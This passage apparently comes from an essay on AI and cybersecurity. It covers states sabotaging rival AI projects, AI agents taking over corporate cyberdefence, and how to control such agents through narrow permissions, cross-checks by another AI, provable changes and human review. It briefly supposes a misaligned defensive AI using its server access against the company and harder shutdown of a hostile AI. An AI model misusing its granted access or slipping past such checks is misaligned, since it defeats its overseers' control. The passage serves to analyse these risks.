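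Better security would also take away a tool that people might use against AI. Covert cyberattacks are the mildest form of the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten. If these attacks stopped working, a government that wanted to stop a rival's project might have to choose between diplomacy and missile strikes. It would also be harder to shut down an AI that a hostile country was hosting.

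Finally, people may make hacking hard by putting AI in charge of defence, which would itself hand control to AI. Few companies have enough staff to deal with more than 1,000 new flaws a month. OpenAI argues that safeguards must now work as fast as the AI agents they are meant to stop. *Artificial Intelligence Is Empowering Cyberdefense* (IEEE Computer Society, 2026) reports that leading security teams already use groups of AI agents to detect, isolate and fix threats in hours instead of days, but warns that such agents could become an insider risk.

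An AI that defends a company by changing the code on its servers already has much of what a hacker would want. If it is misaligned, it may not need to hack anything, even if hacking is nearly impossible for everyone else. The company can reduce this risk by giving the AI narrow permissions, such as letting it block suspicious traffic but not read messages, and by having people or another supplier's AI approve its changes. For the most important code, the company could accept only changes that come with a proof that a separate program can check. But most software has no precise specification to prove anything about, so the company would have to pay people to review the AI's changes, and it would be tempted to stop once the AI had gone a few years without a mistake.
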